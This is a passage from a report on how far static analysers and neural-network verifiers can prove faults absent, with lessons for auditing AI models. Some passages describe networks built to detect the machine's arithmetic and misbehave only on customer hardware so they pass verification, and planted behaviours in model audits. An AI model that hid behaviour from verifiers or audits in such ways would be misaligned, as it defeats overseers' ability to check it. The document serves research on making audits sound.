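Other assumptions came from the users. The Airbus engineers gave Astrée a range for every sensor input, specified that sines and cosines lie between −1 and 1, and set a maximum of 3,600,000 clock ticks, which is ten hours at 10 milliseconds per tick. Astrée can check users' hints about how to analyse the code, but it cannot check the facts they supply about the outside world. If a sensor delivers a value outside its stated range, the proof no longer applies.

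Finally, the analyser had to be correct, and analysers are large programs with bugs of their own. In *Testing static analyzers with randomly generated programs*, Cuoq, Monate and colleagues found and fixed fifty bugs in Frama-C, an analyser for C that was already fairly mature. According to a blog post by Regehr, a member of the team, they made Frama-C execute random programs and compared its results with those of ordinary compilers.

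A supposedly sound analyser can miss faults because of bugs in its own code. In *Automated Soundness Testing of Program Analyzers*, Fleischmann (2024) tested eight analysers on generated programs that were certain to contain an error, so any clean report was a mistake. Five of the analysers made such mistakes. *Beyond Locks and Thread IDs* (2026) presents short programs that some verification tools wrongly report as free of data races, where two parts of a program use the same memory at once without coordination. Hermenegildo's *Checkification* (2025) describes a way to test an analyser's conclusions while the program runs, which revealed many bugs in the analyser CiaoPP.

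In these cases, the mistakes come from the code that implements the theory, not from the theory itself. According to *Sound State Encodings in Translational Separation Logic Verifiers (Extended Version)* (2026), the verifier VerCors translated two sizes of integer into the same type and so lost the difference between them. Testing can't rule out such errors, because the soundness condition must hold for every one of infinitely many possible descriptions. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) therefore checks each proposed update rule with a separate verifier. That verifier could also have bugs, but a mistake now goes undetected only if both tools fail.

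### "No run-time errors" and a safe aircraft

Even a perfect proof of this kind does little to establish that an aircraft is safe. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Souyris and Delmas list sensors, hydraulic pipes and electrical cables alongside computers as parts that must all contribute to safety. They also name several other software properties that need their own analyses, including how long each computation takes and how much rounding error builds up. A program could pass all of these analyses and still move the rudder the wrong way, because none of them specifies which way it should move.

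Cousot (2009) describes an Airbus flight on which a faulty sensor unit sent wrong values to the flight-control computers, causing false stall warnings among other effects. Software can process a wrong value without performing an illegal operation. A proof that covers every input in the permitted range guarantees that the program won't crash on such a value, but not that it will respond sensibly.

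### Preconditions for a sound audit

The Airbus case suggests six conditions that a sound audit of any system must meet:

1. The system has an exact definition, down to the rounding of numbers, and the auditors examine the version that people will use.
2. Somebody has defined the fault precisely enough for a machine to check whether a given state or output is an instance of it.
3. The analysis covers every input and state that the assumptions allow, using rules that satisfy the soundness condition.
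4. The analysis is precise enough to leave a manageable number of alarms, and the auditors settle every one.
5. The auditors state their assumptions about inputs, hardware and surroundings, and these hold in use.
6. The auditing software works correctly, and someone other than its developers can check that it does.

The sixth requirement is slightly stronger than soundness needs, because a correct tool is sound even if nobody checks it. But without a check, nobody has good grounds to rely on the result.

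A language model nearly meets the first condition. Its weights and a fixed series of arithmetic operations define what it computes, although rounding can differ between machines. The second is much harder to meet, because nobody has expressed "conceals a political bias" as a condition that a machine can check on every output. The auditing agents described earlier don't meet the third, because they cover only the inputs they try.

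## Why do most deployed analysers give up soundness, and what do they promise instead?

Most analysers for everyday software don't cover every input and state, usually by design. *In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues, 2015), a manifesto by ten researchers, reports that they knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool without deliberately unsound design choices. Tool builders generally know how to treat the difficult parts of a language soundly, but doing so would make the analysis too slow or too imprecise to use.

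### Code that hides from the analyser

Suppose a restaurant chain has several rules for splitting a bill, and each restaurant names its rule in a settings file:

```
1  name = read_setting("bill_rule")
2  rule = find_function(name)
3  amount = rule(bill, people)
```

This is an example of reflection, in which a running program looks up one of its own parts by name. The analyser can't determine which function line 3 calls, because that depends on what the settings file will contain. To stay sound, it could assume that line 3 might do anything, but it would then lose most of what it had worked out about the program's variables and raise alarms from there on. The analysis would also slow down, because vague results are large and take longer to compute with.

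Many analysers instead treat line 3 as if it does nothing. If no other line calls the faulty `share` function from the first example, the analyser never examines that function, and the program can pass without a warning.

Other features cause similar trouble. Java programs can call native code, which is written in a language such as C and which a Java analyser can't read. Programs can load more code while they run, and JavaScript's `eval` command runs any piece of text as code. A C program can calculate a memory address and write to it, so a single instruction could in principle change almost any variable.

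Livshits and colleagues call an analyser "soundy" if it treats most of a language soundly and deliberately ignores a few features that experts know about. They want authors to list the ignored features and measure how much the omissions matter. The list alone isn't enough. For example, a guarantee that excludes `eval` is of little use for JavaScript, because very few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval` altogether. When the group asked experts how often C and C++ programs use dangerous features such as pointer arithmetic, nobody could name a reliable survey. Published soundness proofs don't show how much the omissions matter either. Smaragdakis, a member of the group, points out in a lecture that these proofs cover a limited language without the troublesome features.

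### Guaranteeing the alarms instead

A bug finder can make the opposite promise, that every fault it reports is real. O'Hearn (2019), in *Incorrectness logic*, gave this promise a mathematical basis. Let p be the set of states in which a piece of code c may start, and let sp(c, p) be the exact set of states in which it can end. An analyser computes some description q of the end states. *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness* sets the two requirements side by side:

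- To prove the absence of faults, q ⊇ sp(c, p): the description includes every reachable state and perhaps some others (over-approximation).
- To prove the presence of a fault, q ⊆ sp(c, p): the description includes only reachable states and perhaps not all of them (under-approximation).

The original `share` function might be called with a bill of 60 and a party of one to four. After line 2 sets `guests` to `people - 1`, the possible values of (people, guests) are (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3). An under-approximating analyser may keep only (1, 0) and discard the rest. The bill isn't zero, so execution continues to line 5, where the program divides 60 by 0. The resulting alarm is certain to be correct, and the analyser can report an input that triggers the crash.

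In the repaired function, the state (1, 0) exits at line 4 and the function divides by 1, 2 and 3 in the other three states, so there is no error to report. The range-tracking analyser's false alarm came from combinations such as (2, 0), which fit the two variables' separate ranges but never occur in a run. An under-approximating analyser may drop whole cases, but it must not add such states, so it has to keep every fact that limits the remaining cases to states that real runs produce.

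Dropping paths makes the method practical on big programs, which have too many paths to follow them all. *Outcome Separation Logic* (2023) notes that O'Hearn considered the ability to drop paths crucial to finding bugs at large scale. However, a clean report doesn't guarantee that the dropped paths are free of bugs.

According to *Outcome Logic* (2024), Facebook's analyser Infer originally tried to prove code correct. Proofs sometimes failed because the computation was intractable, and often because the code really did contain bugs. A failed proof doesn't establish that a bug exists, so the team built Pulse, a new analysis with a different logical foundation. *Mizzle* (2026) presents an under-approximate logic for concurrent programs, in which several threads of instructions run at once, and applies it to certifying bugs in the work of AI agents. A developer who has a proof doesn't have to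 trust the agent's account of the bug.

### The RacerD theorem

RacerD, also from Facebook, looks for data races in Java programs. It reports a race when two threads access the same memory, at least one of them writes to it, and they hold no common lock (a marker that only one thread can hold at a time). It misses some races by design. *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* (Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey, 2018) describes two attempts to catch more of them, one of which tracked different names for the same memory. Both caused so many false alarms that neither went into production.

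RacerD doesn't strictly under-approximate either. At an "if" statement, it pools the memory accesses from both branches without checking whether any run could take those branches. Following each path separately would have made it too slow, and keeping only the accesses common to both branches would have missed many races. Developers had still fixed over 2,500 of the races it found, and Gorogiannis and colleagues wanted to know why its alarms were so accurate.

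They proved that a modified version, RacerDX, raises no false alarms in a simplified programming language. The theorem concerns two methods (Java's word for functions) that reach memory through a path such as `order.table.guests`, where each name leads to the next. It guarantees that some starting state and some order of execution produce a race if:

- both methods follow the same sequence of names after the first;
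- neither method reads or changes an earlier part of its path, such as `order.table`;
- at least one of the two accesses is a write;
- at most one of the methods holds the lock at its access.

The proof constructs the race by starting both methods with paths that lead to the same place in memory, then running the one without the lock until just before its access. The other method can then take the lock if it needs to, and run until just before its own access. Neither has changed where the paths lead, so both are about to access the same memory at once.

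The simplified language has two threads, one lock and no functions that call themselves. Its most important assumption is that a run can take either branch of any "if" statement. Some real programs prevent a race by testing a flag first, which breaks this assumption and can make the analyser raise a false alarm. Gorogiannis and colleagues accepted that risk because most of Facebook's product code used simple locking instead.

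RacerDX also misses more races than RacerD. On five open-source Java projects, it made 10 to 57 percent fewer reports. On a sixth, RacerD had made only two reports. The researchers checked a sample of the lost reports, and all of them were real races. Facebook kept RacerD in production even though the theorem does not cover it, but RacerD's developers used the theorem as a guide when they changed the tool.

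### How many faults do ordinary checkers miss?

Most bug finders have no such theorem in either direction, so the only way to learn what they miss is to test them on known faults. In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find*, Habib and Pradel (2018) ran three widely used checkers, Error Prone, SpotBugs and Infer, on code from 15 popular Java projects containing 594 bugs that developers had since fixed.

It was difficult to decide what counts as finding a bug. An earlier study by Thung and colleagues counted a bug as found whenever a tool printed any warning on a faulty line, and reported detection rates between 50 and 95 percent. But one of the tools flagged up to 57 percent of all lines, so it would often have flagged the right line by chance.

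Habib and Pradel used two automatic filters. One kept warnings on lines that the developers changed to fix the bug, and the other kept warnings that disappeared after the fix. Together the filters reduced 5,247 warnings to 153 candidates, which the researchers read one by one. In one candidate, the bug was that a multiplication function failed to treat certain numbers separately, but the tool had warned about a missing label on the same function, so the match was a coincidence. In another, a function that computes the week of a date ignored the time zone it was given, and the tool had warned of exactly that.

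The three checkers together found 27 of the 594 bugs, or 4.5 percent. SpotBugs found the most, with 18. The checkers largely complemented each other, since only 4 of the 27 bugs appeared in more than one checker's warnings.

To learn why the tools missed the rest, Habib and Pradel examined a random sample of 20. Fourteen were specific to the application. For example, a programmer had forgotten a special case, or it was hard to tell from the code whether the behaviour was intended. No general rule describes such faults, so better mathematics wouldn't help an analyser find them without a specification to check. Slight variants of existing rules could have caught some of the others. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (2024) reports that several similar studies also found that tools missed faults because they had no rule for them or because the faults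 were specific to their domain.

The 4.5 percent figure may not hold in general. The collection would have missed any bug that a developer caught with a checker and fixed before saving the code. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) caution that studies of these tools conflict, and that the choice of bugs and the scoring method influence the results.

Reported detection rates are much higher for planted bugs. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code* notes that many evaluations on artificial bugs report rates of around 80 percent for some analysers, and even 100 percent for certain types of bug. These bugs are relatively easy to detect because inserting one usually means changing a single instruction. The C and Java figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to justify caution about any tool whose makers have tested it only on planted bugs.

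### Heartbleed

An average over hundreds of bugs also hides how much harm one of them can do. Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that much of the web used for encryption. One computer could send another a short "heartbeat" message with a number stating its length, and the other would send the message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the number was correct, so an attacker could send a tiny message, claim it was thousands of characters long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords.

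Heartbleed was a familiar kind of fault, reading past the end of a stored message, and many tools looked for such faults. *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014) nevertheless lists the commercial analysers Coverity, CodeSonar and Klocwork (in its normal configuration) among the tools that missed it. A team at Google found it by reviewing the source code, and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it separately by sending malformed messages to running software. One free analyser, CQual++, could apparently detect it, according to an anonymous user who also called the tool "a bit difficult to run and interpret".

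Analysers usually look for such faults by marking outside data as "tainted" and following it to sensitive operations, such as copying memory. Lippert (2014), in *Heartbleed and static analysis*, explains that the sensitive operations are fairly easy to identify, but deciding which data to mark can be hard. In OpenSSL, the route from the network to the faulty copy was long and indirect. Black Duck's *Detecting Heartbleed with Static Analysis*, Coverity's own account, attributes the miss to a design that balanced thorough tracking against false alarms and running time. GrammaTech's *Finding Heartbleed with CodeSonar* describes a similar compromise, with default settings that favoured speed.

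Coverity's engineers soon found a shortcut that let their analyser report Heartbleed. Numbers that arrive over a network often have their bytes in the opposite order from the one the computer uses, so programs swap the bytes. The engineers guessed that a number with swapped bytes had probably come from outside, and had the analyser treat it as tainted. GrammaTech confirmed that the same shortcut worked in CodeSonar but considered it fragile, because programmers can write a byte swap in many ways and some computers don't need one. Its engineers instead improved an unfinished checker that followed tainted data from the network. This also reported the flaw, although the work was still experimental.

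Such repairs are hard to judge because the people who made them already knew which bug they had to catch. Regehr, in *A New Development for Coverity and Heartbleed*, points out that anyone can write an analyser that catches Heartbleed by flagging every line. A useful repair must also catch other faults, without raising too many false alarms. In a 2015 message on a mailing list hosted by Openwall, the writer asked whether the vendors' improvements would do this or would mostly find Heartbleed again, and judged the answer "unfortunately mixed". *Dealing with Code That Is Opaque to Static Analysis* (Miller, Kupsch and colleagues, 2016) reports that the analysers it tested missed both Heartbleed and a later flaw in glibc, a basic Linux library.

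### Three honest promises

The strongest promise a toolmaker can make is "no faults of class X, under assumptions A". Astrée's developers made this promise for run-time errors in Airbus code. The makers of a soundy analyser can make it too if they assume the program uses none of the features the tool ignores, but the user then has to check that assumption.

A guarantee that every alarm is real is useful to a developer with limited time, but it gives no reason to trust a report with no alarms. It also depends on assumptions, as the RacerD theorem shows.

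Most commercial tools are meant to find many faults, with no guarantee that they find them all. Coverity's founders, whom Wheeler quotes, wrote of errors that they "tried to find as many of them as possible" and did not verify their absence. Such a tool can be well worth running, but the only way to learn how well it works is to test it on known faults.

Like these commercial tools, today's automated model audits can't guarantee that a behaviour is absent, because the agent examines only a sample of inputs and nobody has proved that its tools would reveal the behaviour on the others. Nor can they guarantee that every alarm is real. If an agent gets the target model to misbehave, other people can rerun the prompt to check, but a finding based on an NLA's description of an activation may be a confabulation. Audits can offer only a detection rate, which researchers measure mostly on planted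 behaviours, so it may overstate what the same agent would find in a model whose faults nobody planted.

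## How many false alarms will people tolerate?

A tool's detection rate measures how many faults it reports, but the reports don't help if people have stopped paying attention to them. Several companies that built or deployed static analysers have published figures on how many false alarms it takes for this to happen. The limits they settled on range from no false alarms to about 30 percent, depending on who reads the alarms and when.

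### Coverity's customers

By the end of 2009, about 700 customers had licensed Coverity's analyser. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010), written by the analyser's makers, reports that a rate above 30 percent false alarms easily causes problems. People ignore the tool and miss the real faults among the false ones. Because they trust it less, they then dismiss complicated true alarms as false, which lowers their trust further. They also tended to give up on the tool if the first three or so alarms were false. The company aimed for less than 20 percent false alarms in its established checkers, and when it had to choose between finding more faults and raising fewer false alarms, it usually chose fewer false alarms. These figures come from sales and support experience, not from an experiment.

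True alarms could start the same cycle, because users commonly labelled any alarm they didn't understand as false. At one meeting, a programmer wrongly insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one place past the end of an array, and could not be persuaded that the alarms were correct. Coverity therefore abandoned some analyses whose results were hard to explain. For many years it left out checkers for concurrency errors, which it could find without too much difficulty but could not explain to many users.

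Customers also wanted the same results from every version. One company fixed about 1,200 of the 2,400 errors that version 2.4 reported, then upgraded to version 3.6, which reported 3,600. The manager was furious that the upgrade seemed to undo the team's work, and that the old version had missed so much. Coverity tried to keep the change in results below 5 percent per release, which ruled out many improvements and any randomness in the analysis. Some customers refused to upgrade before a release of their own software, most often those that used the analyser to decide whether the software was ready.

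### Google's definition of a false alarm

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes Google's three failed attempts to get its engineers to use FindBugs, a free checker for Java. In 2006 a small team began running FindBugs every night on the whole codebase and listing the results on a dashboard. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the dashboard, which was outside their normal work and mixed new alarms with old ones.

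The team then sorted the new alarms by hand and filed bug reports for the most important ones. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746. Only 640 of the warnings they reviewed, or 16 percent, led to a fix. Many of the others were real bugs that weren't important enough to fix.

Google's third attempt showed the alarms during code review, where a colleague checks each change before it joins the codebase. Google dropped this in 2011. Developers had lost confidence in the tool, and they could customise which alarms they saw, so people working on the same code got different results.

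Google now counts "effective false positives", which are alarms that developers see but take no positive action on. An alarm about a real fault counts as one if the developer doesn't understand it and ignores it, but a mistaken alarm that prompts the developer to make the code clearer doesn't. Google's later platform, Tricorder, shows alarms from many analysers during code review and allows up to 10 percent effective false positives. Sadowski chose this figure "somewhat arbitrarily", but it seems to satisfy developers and matches the limit at other companies. Checks that stop a program from compiling must have no effective false positives.

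People who see a Tricorder alarm can click "Please fix" or "Not useful", and the team disables any analyser whose ratio of "Not useful" clicks exceeds 10 percent until its author improves it. In January 2018 the platform received about 5,000 "Please fix" and 250 "Not useful" clicks a day. "Not useful" clicks were therefore less than 5 percent of the total, although this leaves out alarms that people ignored.

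One analyser warned programmers when they passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week somebody complained that the warning was wrong, but it was always correct, because the function accepted only one kind of placeholder and the programmer had used another. The team rewrote the message to explain this, and the complaints stopped.

### The same analyser, nightly and in code review

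*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes the first deployment of the company's analyser, Infer. Infer ran once a night on Facebook's Android code. The team went through the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers best able to resolve them. Almost nobody acted, even though the team believed that fewer than 20 percent of the alarms were false.

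The team then had Infer comment on each change during code review, usually within 15 to 20 minutes, and developers fixed over 70 percent of what it reported. The analysis and its false-alarm rate had not changed. Developers explained that an alarm about other code forced them to drop the problem they were working on. An old fault might also be irrelevant to their current work, or be the responsibility of somebody who had left.

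Some of Infer's improvement may have come from more important alarms, as well as from better timing. The comparison was not a controlled experiment. The nightly trial was small, and its alarms concerned code already in the codebase, while the later ones concerned newly written code. At Google, developers judged that 74 percent of the issues flagged when they compiled new code were real problems, compared with 21 percent of those in code already checked in. Testing and review had probably already caught many of the worst errors in the checked-in code.

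### What developers report and what they do

Surveys confirm that false alarms annoy developers, but other faults in the tools annoy them as much. Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013). Fourteen complained about the tools' output, including false alarms and the number of warnings. Nineteen said the tools didn't adequately explain what was wrong, why it mattered or what to do instead.

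*What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis* (Christakis and Bird, 2016) reports a survey of developers at Microsoft that received 375 responses. Out of 15 difficulties with analysers, false alarms ranked third, behind unwanted default checks and badly written warnings. "Misses too many issues" ranked second to last. Only 9 percent of respondents had stopped using analysers, most often because of a change in team policy, a move to another team or company, or the lack of a suitable tool.

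Some projects tolerate far more unproductive alarms than Google's limit would allow. Imtiaz, Murphy and Williams (2019), in *How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?*, studied five open-source projects, including Linux and Firefox, that had used Coverity for at least five years. They counted an alarm as acted on if it disappeared after somebody changed the affected file, unless the change deleted the file or suppressed the alarm. By this measure, developers acted on 27.4 to 49.5 percent of each project's alarms, with a median of 36.7 percent. The fixes typically changed about four lines, but the median time to fix an alarm ranged from 36 to 245 days. In four of the five projects, developers didn't fix alarms significantly faster when Coverity rated them as severe.

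More than half the alarms in every project therefore led to no fix, yet the projects kept using the tool. But the researchers chose projects that had used Coverity for years, so the sample leaves out any that gave up on it in frustration. An alarm that led to no fix also isn't necessarily false. Developers marked only 2.5 to 7.4 percent of alarms as false in the four C and C++ projects, but 44 percent in the one Java project, and they never classified many of the others.

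Guo and Engler's *Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports* (2009) provides better evidence that false alarms themselves reduce attention. They tracked 2,125 Coverity reports on Linux from 2006 and 2007 and recorded which ones developers examined. For the two checkers with the highest false-alarm rates, developers examined 72 percent of the reports from the first scan, but only 37 and 41 percent of those from later scans. Across all the checkers, the share fell only from 63 to 59 percent, so a general loss of interest doesn't explain the drop.

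Developers may also have become more tolerant of false alarms. In the blog *Eyes Above The Waves*, O'Callahan (2017) describes people in various projects working through large numbers of them in case a few were real, and suggests that developers may have come to value the subtle bugs that analysers find.

### Why false alarms pile up

Developers fix real faults and ignore false alarms, so the false alarms accumulate. Andy Chou of Coverity made this point in a one-page paper for the 2005 *Workshop on the Evaluation of Software Defect Detection Tools*.

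Suppose 20 percent of an analyser's alarms are false, and its first run on a program raises 100 alarms. The developers fix the 80 real faults. New code then adds 10 alarms, of which 8 are real. The next report lists 30 alarms: the 8 new faults, 2 new false alarms and the 20 false alarms from the first run. The analyser is as accurate as before, but 73 percent of the alarms on the list are now false.

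One remedy is to let users mark an alarm as false so that the tool hides it in future. The tool must then recognise the same alarm after the surrounding code changes, because Chou found that users very much dislike seeing a dismissed alarm return. Users can instead put a note in the source code, but many refuse to change their code for a tool. They can also override the decision in the analysis that caused the false alarm, which may remove a whole group of false alarms but can make the analyser miss other bugs. Infer and Tricorder largely avoid the problem by mainly reporting alarms that a new code change introduces.

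### How patience limits what a tool can find

Suppose an analyser identifies 100 suspicious places in a program. It has strong evidence for 40 of them, of which 36 are real faults, and weak evidence for the other 60, of which 14 are real. If it reports everything, it finds all 50 faults, but half its alarms are false. If it reports only the 40 strong cases, 10 percent of its alarms are false, but it misses 14 faults. A company that tolerates at most 10 percent false alarms has to accept those missed faults, however good the analyser's mathematics is.

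A more precise analysis can sometimes avoid this choice. Octagons, for example, removed the false alarm on the repaired bill-splitting function without hiding any real fault. But precision takes computing time and expert work, and when a team has no more of either, it can only reduce false alarms by reporting less. Google doesn't run its more sophisticated analyses across the company, partly because its teams would first have to cut the analyses' false-alarm rates dramatically. Coverity chose to leave out concurrency checkers, so its clean reports were no evidence that code was free of concurrency faults.

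Users mostly push for fewer false alarms, because they see every false alarm but learn of a missed fault only if it causes trouble or another method finds it. Bessey and colleagues did meet customers who planted bugs to test the tool or asked about one that had recently hurt them. Without such checks, a toolmaker who responds to complaints will tend to make the tool raise fewer alarms, and users may not notice that it also finds fewer faults.

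### From developers to safety teams

Audits of AI models are read by a few specialists, not thousands of programmers with other work to finish. Evidence from software suggests that specialists accept more false alarms. Airbus engineers using Astrée resolved all 467 of its alarms, nearly all of them false, though mostly by making the analysis more precise rather than by inspecting each alarm.

Facebook's security engineers are a closer match. They use Zoncolan, an analyser that looks for security and privacy faults, and they see all its alarms on a dashboard, an arrangement that failed with Google's ordinary developers. Distefano and colleagues accept more false alarms for these faults because a missed one could do serious harm. Zoncolan detected 43.3 percent of the company's severe security bugs, more than either manual reviews or reports from outsiders. Still, people acted on about 80 percent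 of its reports, so these figures don't show how many false alarms the specialists would tolerate. The engineer on call also has limited time, and Facebook runs only about a third of Zoncolan's categories during code review.

It is debatable whether safety teams would be as patient. An engineer can usually tell whether an alarm about code is real by studying the code, but a safety team may have no comparable way to check whether a statement from an NLA is a confabulation. Even a correct finding about a model's activations could be dropped, as Coverity's concurrency errors were, if nobody can explain it to the people who decide on the release.

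The stakes provide another argument for patience. Let p be the chance that an alarm is true, L the loss that the team avoids by acting on a true alarm, and c the cost of investigating. Investigating is worthwhile if

pL > c.

If an investigation takes one day and a true finding prevents harm equivalent to 1,000 days of work, the team should investigate even if 99 percent of alarms are false. Xie and colleagues reasoned similarly in 2005, when they predicted that users would give up more convenience for soundness where one missed bug could be catastrophic.

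This calculation shows what a safety team should do, but Guo and Engler's results suggest that people become less willing to investigate after a run of false alarms. A finding that delays a release also costs the company money, which gives its staff a reason to doubt the finding. The evidence for this comes from software, where Coverity's customers postponed upgrades that might have revealed more errors before a release.

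Auditing agents make it easier to give in to such pressure, because their results vary from run to run. The AuditBench agent with a sparse autoencoder, for example, succeeded in only half its runs on the same target. At that rate, three independent runs will include at least one that misses the behaviour seven times out of eight. A team that reruns an audit after an alarm and accepts the first clean report will therefore often dismiss a true finding. It should investigate the alarms from every run.

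Auditing a model throughout training, as Facebook's experience with Infer might suggest, would raise alarms while developers can still change the model easily. But early and frequent alarms may do harm in model training that they don't do in code review. A programmer responds to an alarm by correcting a particular piece of code, whereas an AI developer may retrain the model until the alarm disappears, which risks the undetectable faults described earlier.

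AI agents could also take over much of the work of reading alarms. They can investigate thousands without getting bored, which would make c small and allow a tool to report its doubtful cases too. The field studies from Coverity, Google, Facebook and Linux all involved human readers, so they don't show how well agents would do this. Noisy tools can distract agents too. The agents would have false alarms to sort through, since even a successful AuditBench run may include nine among its ten predictions.

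An agent that sorts alarms will also make mistakes. Suppose an audit finds half of all planted behaviours, and the sorting agent then wrongly dismisses one true alarm in ten. The safety team will hear about only 45 percent of the behaviours. Researchers should therefore measure the detection rate on the findings that reach the safety team.

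## What has been proved about neural networks?

For some neural networks, researchers can prove that a stated fault is absent, which is a stronger guarantee than a detection rate. Tools called network verifiers take a trained network and a range of inputs, and try to prove that the network's output has a given property for every input in the range. They work much like the range-tracking analyser, but analyse layers of neurons instead of lines of code. The largest network in the 2026 competition for such tools had 138 million parameters. But the properties checked are much simpler than "has no concealed political bias", and researchers have only begun to prove properties of language models.

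### Covering a whole box of inputs

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between 0 and 1. It has two ReLU neurons, a and b, and an output y:

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

b = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = 1.5 − a − b

Suppose the network approves a request whenever y is positive, and we want to prove that it approves every request in this box of inputs. A verifier first computes ranges. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between −0.5 and 1.5. That range includes negative numbers, so the verifier hasn't proved this yet. But y never falls below 0.5, because a and b can't both be positive. Separate ranges lose this link between the neurons, just as they lost the link between `people` and `guests` in the repaired bill-splitting function.

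The verifier can recover the link by splitting the box into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, then b is 0 and a is at most 1, so y is at least 0.5. If x₂ is larger, the same argument works with a and b exchanged. The two cases cover the whole box, so the network approves all of the infinitely many inputs in the box. Splitting can require a lot of computation, because each extra neuron can double the number of cases.

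A better description of each neuron can reduce the number of splits. Write z for x₁ − x₂. Between −1 and 1, max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (1 + z)/2, so

a ≤ (1 + z)/2 and b ≤ (1 − z)/2.

Adding these gives a + b ≤ 1, which proves without splitting that y is at least 0.5. The leading verifiers compute linear bounds like these on graphics processors and split only where the bounds are too loose. They also search the box for a counterexample, an input that makes the property false.

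### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The competition used 553 networks, with between 100 and 138 million parameters. Its main track posed 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94 percent), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

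A common property is that the network gives a picture the same label when every pixel changes by no more than a small amount. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 such properties of the 138-million-parameter network, although in some of them only one pixel could change. Three tools settled all 186 problems about the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied in 2017, in less than two minutes each. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

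Transformers are harder to verify because attention involves more complicated arithmetic than ReLUs. The competition's two image-classifying transformers had only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of their 200 properties, each allowing a pixel to change by 1/255 of its full range. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. The α,β-CROWN team, which contributed this set, had removed any problems it found counterexamples for, so the set may not reveal an unsound tool.

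The problems closest to an audit of a chatbot concerned questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model turned generated rewordings of each question into lists of 30 numbers. The task was to determine whether a small classifier gave the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing those lists. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. The proofs cover only the classifier, which has roughly 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that produced the numbers. A rewording that wasn't generated could fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any real sentence.

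The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems with no answers marked wrong. Its developers built it in two months using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Human teams took years to develop verifiers of this quality, so a shortage of specialist programmers may soon matter much less than it did for Astrée.

### Verifiers that prove false things

Verifiers, like other analysers, can have bugs, and testing them requires problems with known answers. One set of problems in the competition uses the construction from Katz and colleagues' hardness proof to turn logic puzzles into networks. It includes 50 puzzles known to have solutions and 50 known to have none. Four tools got all 100 right, even though the general verification problem is NP-complete.

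*SoundnessBench* (2024) trains networks to give wrong answers on a few chosen inputs and right answers almost everywhere else, so that an ordinary search won't find the errors. It has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and a verifier that claims to prove one of the violated properties must be unsound. In the 2026 competition, which used a new version with 60 problems, α,β-CROWN, whose team had contributed the test, found 45 counterexamples, and the third-placed tool, PyRAT, found 7. The organisers marked one of α,β-CROWN's answers and eight of NeuralSAT's as wrong. These counts could include invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Another tool, Agate, had 955 wrong answers, which its developer blames on a bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

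SobolBox, another competitor, reports a property as proved when its search of the network's outputs finds no violation. Its author acknowledges that these verdicts are "high-confidence but unsound".

Rounding is a more basic problem. Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting before adding 1 gives 1. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to show that two verifiers were unsound.

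In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used this to hide behaviour. They built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic on the machine running them and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. A malicious developer could in principle use this method to pass verification with a network that misbehaves only on the customer's hardware.

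One answer is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its rounding. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that general software verifiers don't scale well to large networks. In 2026 the competition's organisers adopted a compromise, under which a counterexample refutes another tool's proof only if it exactly violates the property when run on one fixed version of the software. In the longer term they want every verifier to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check, so that users don't have to trust the verifier.

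### Shorter proofs from understanding

Verifiers like these treat a network only as a series of arithmetic operations. Knowing what those operations are for can make a proof much shorter, as Gross and colleagues showed in 2024. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on each one's accuracy, comparing 102 ways of constructing the proof.

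The simplest proof runs the model on every possible list. Another proof needs less computation because it relies on how these models work. They pay most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. How much attention that number gets depends mainly on the largest number, the second largest, and the last number in the list. The proof can therefore group all lists that share these three numbers and bound the model's worst behaviour in each group. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, for example, there are about 16.8 million lists but at most 262,144 groups.

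| Proof | Average accuracy proved | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 99.9% | about 1 trillion |
| Group lists by three numbers | 98.5% | about 34 million |
| Analyse each path through the model separately | 83.2% | about 2 million |
| Also replace two parts of the model with simple approximations | 30.3% | about 2 million |

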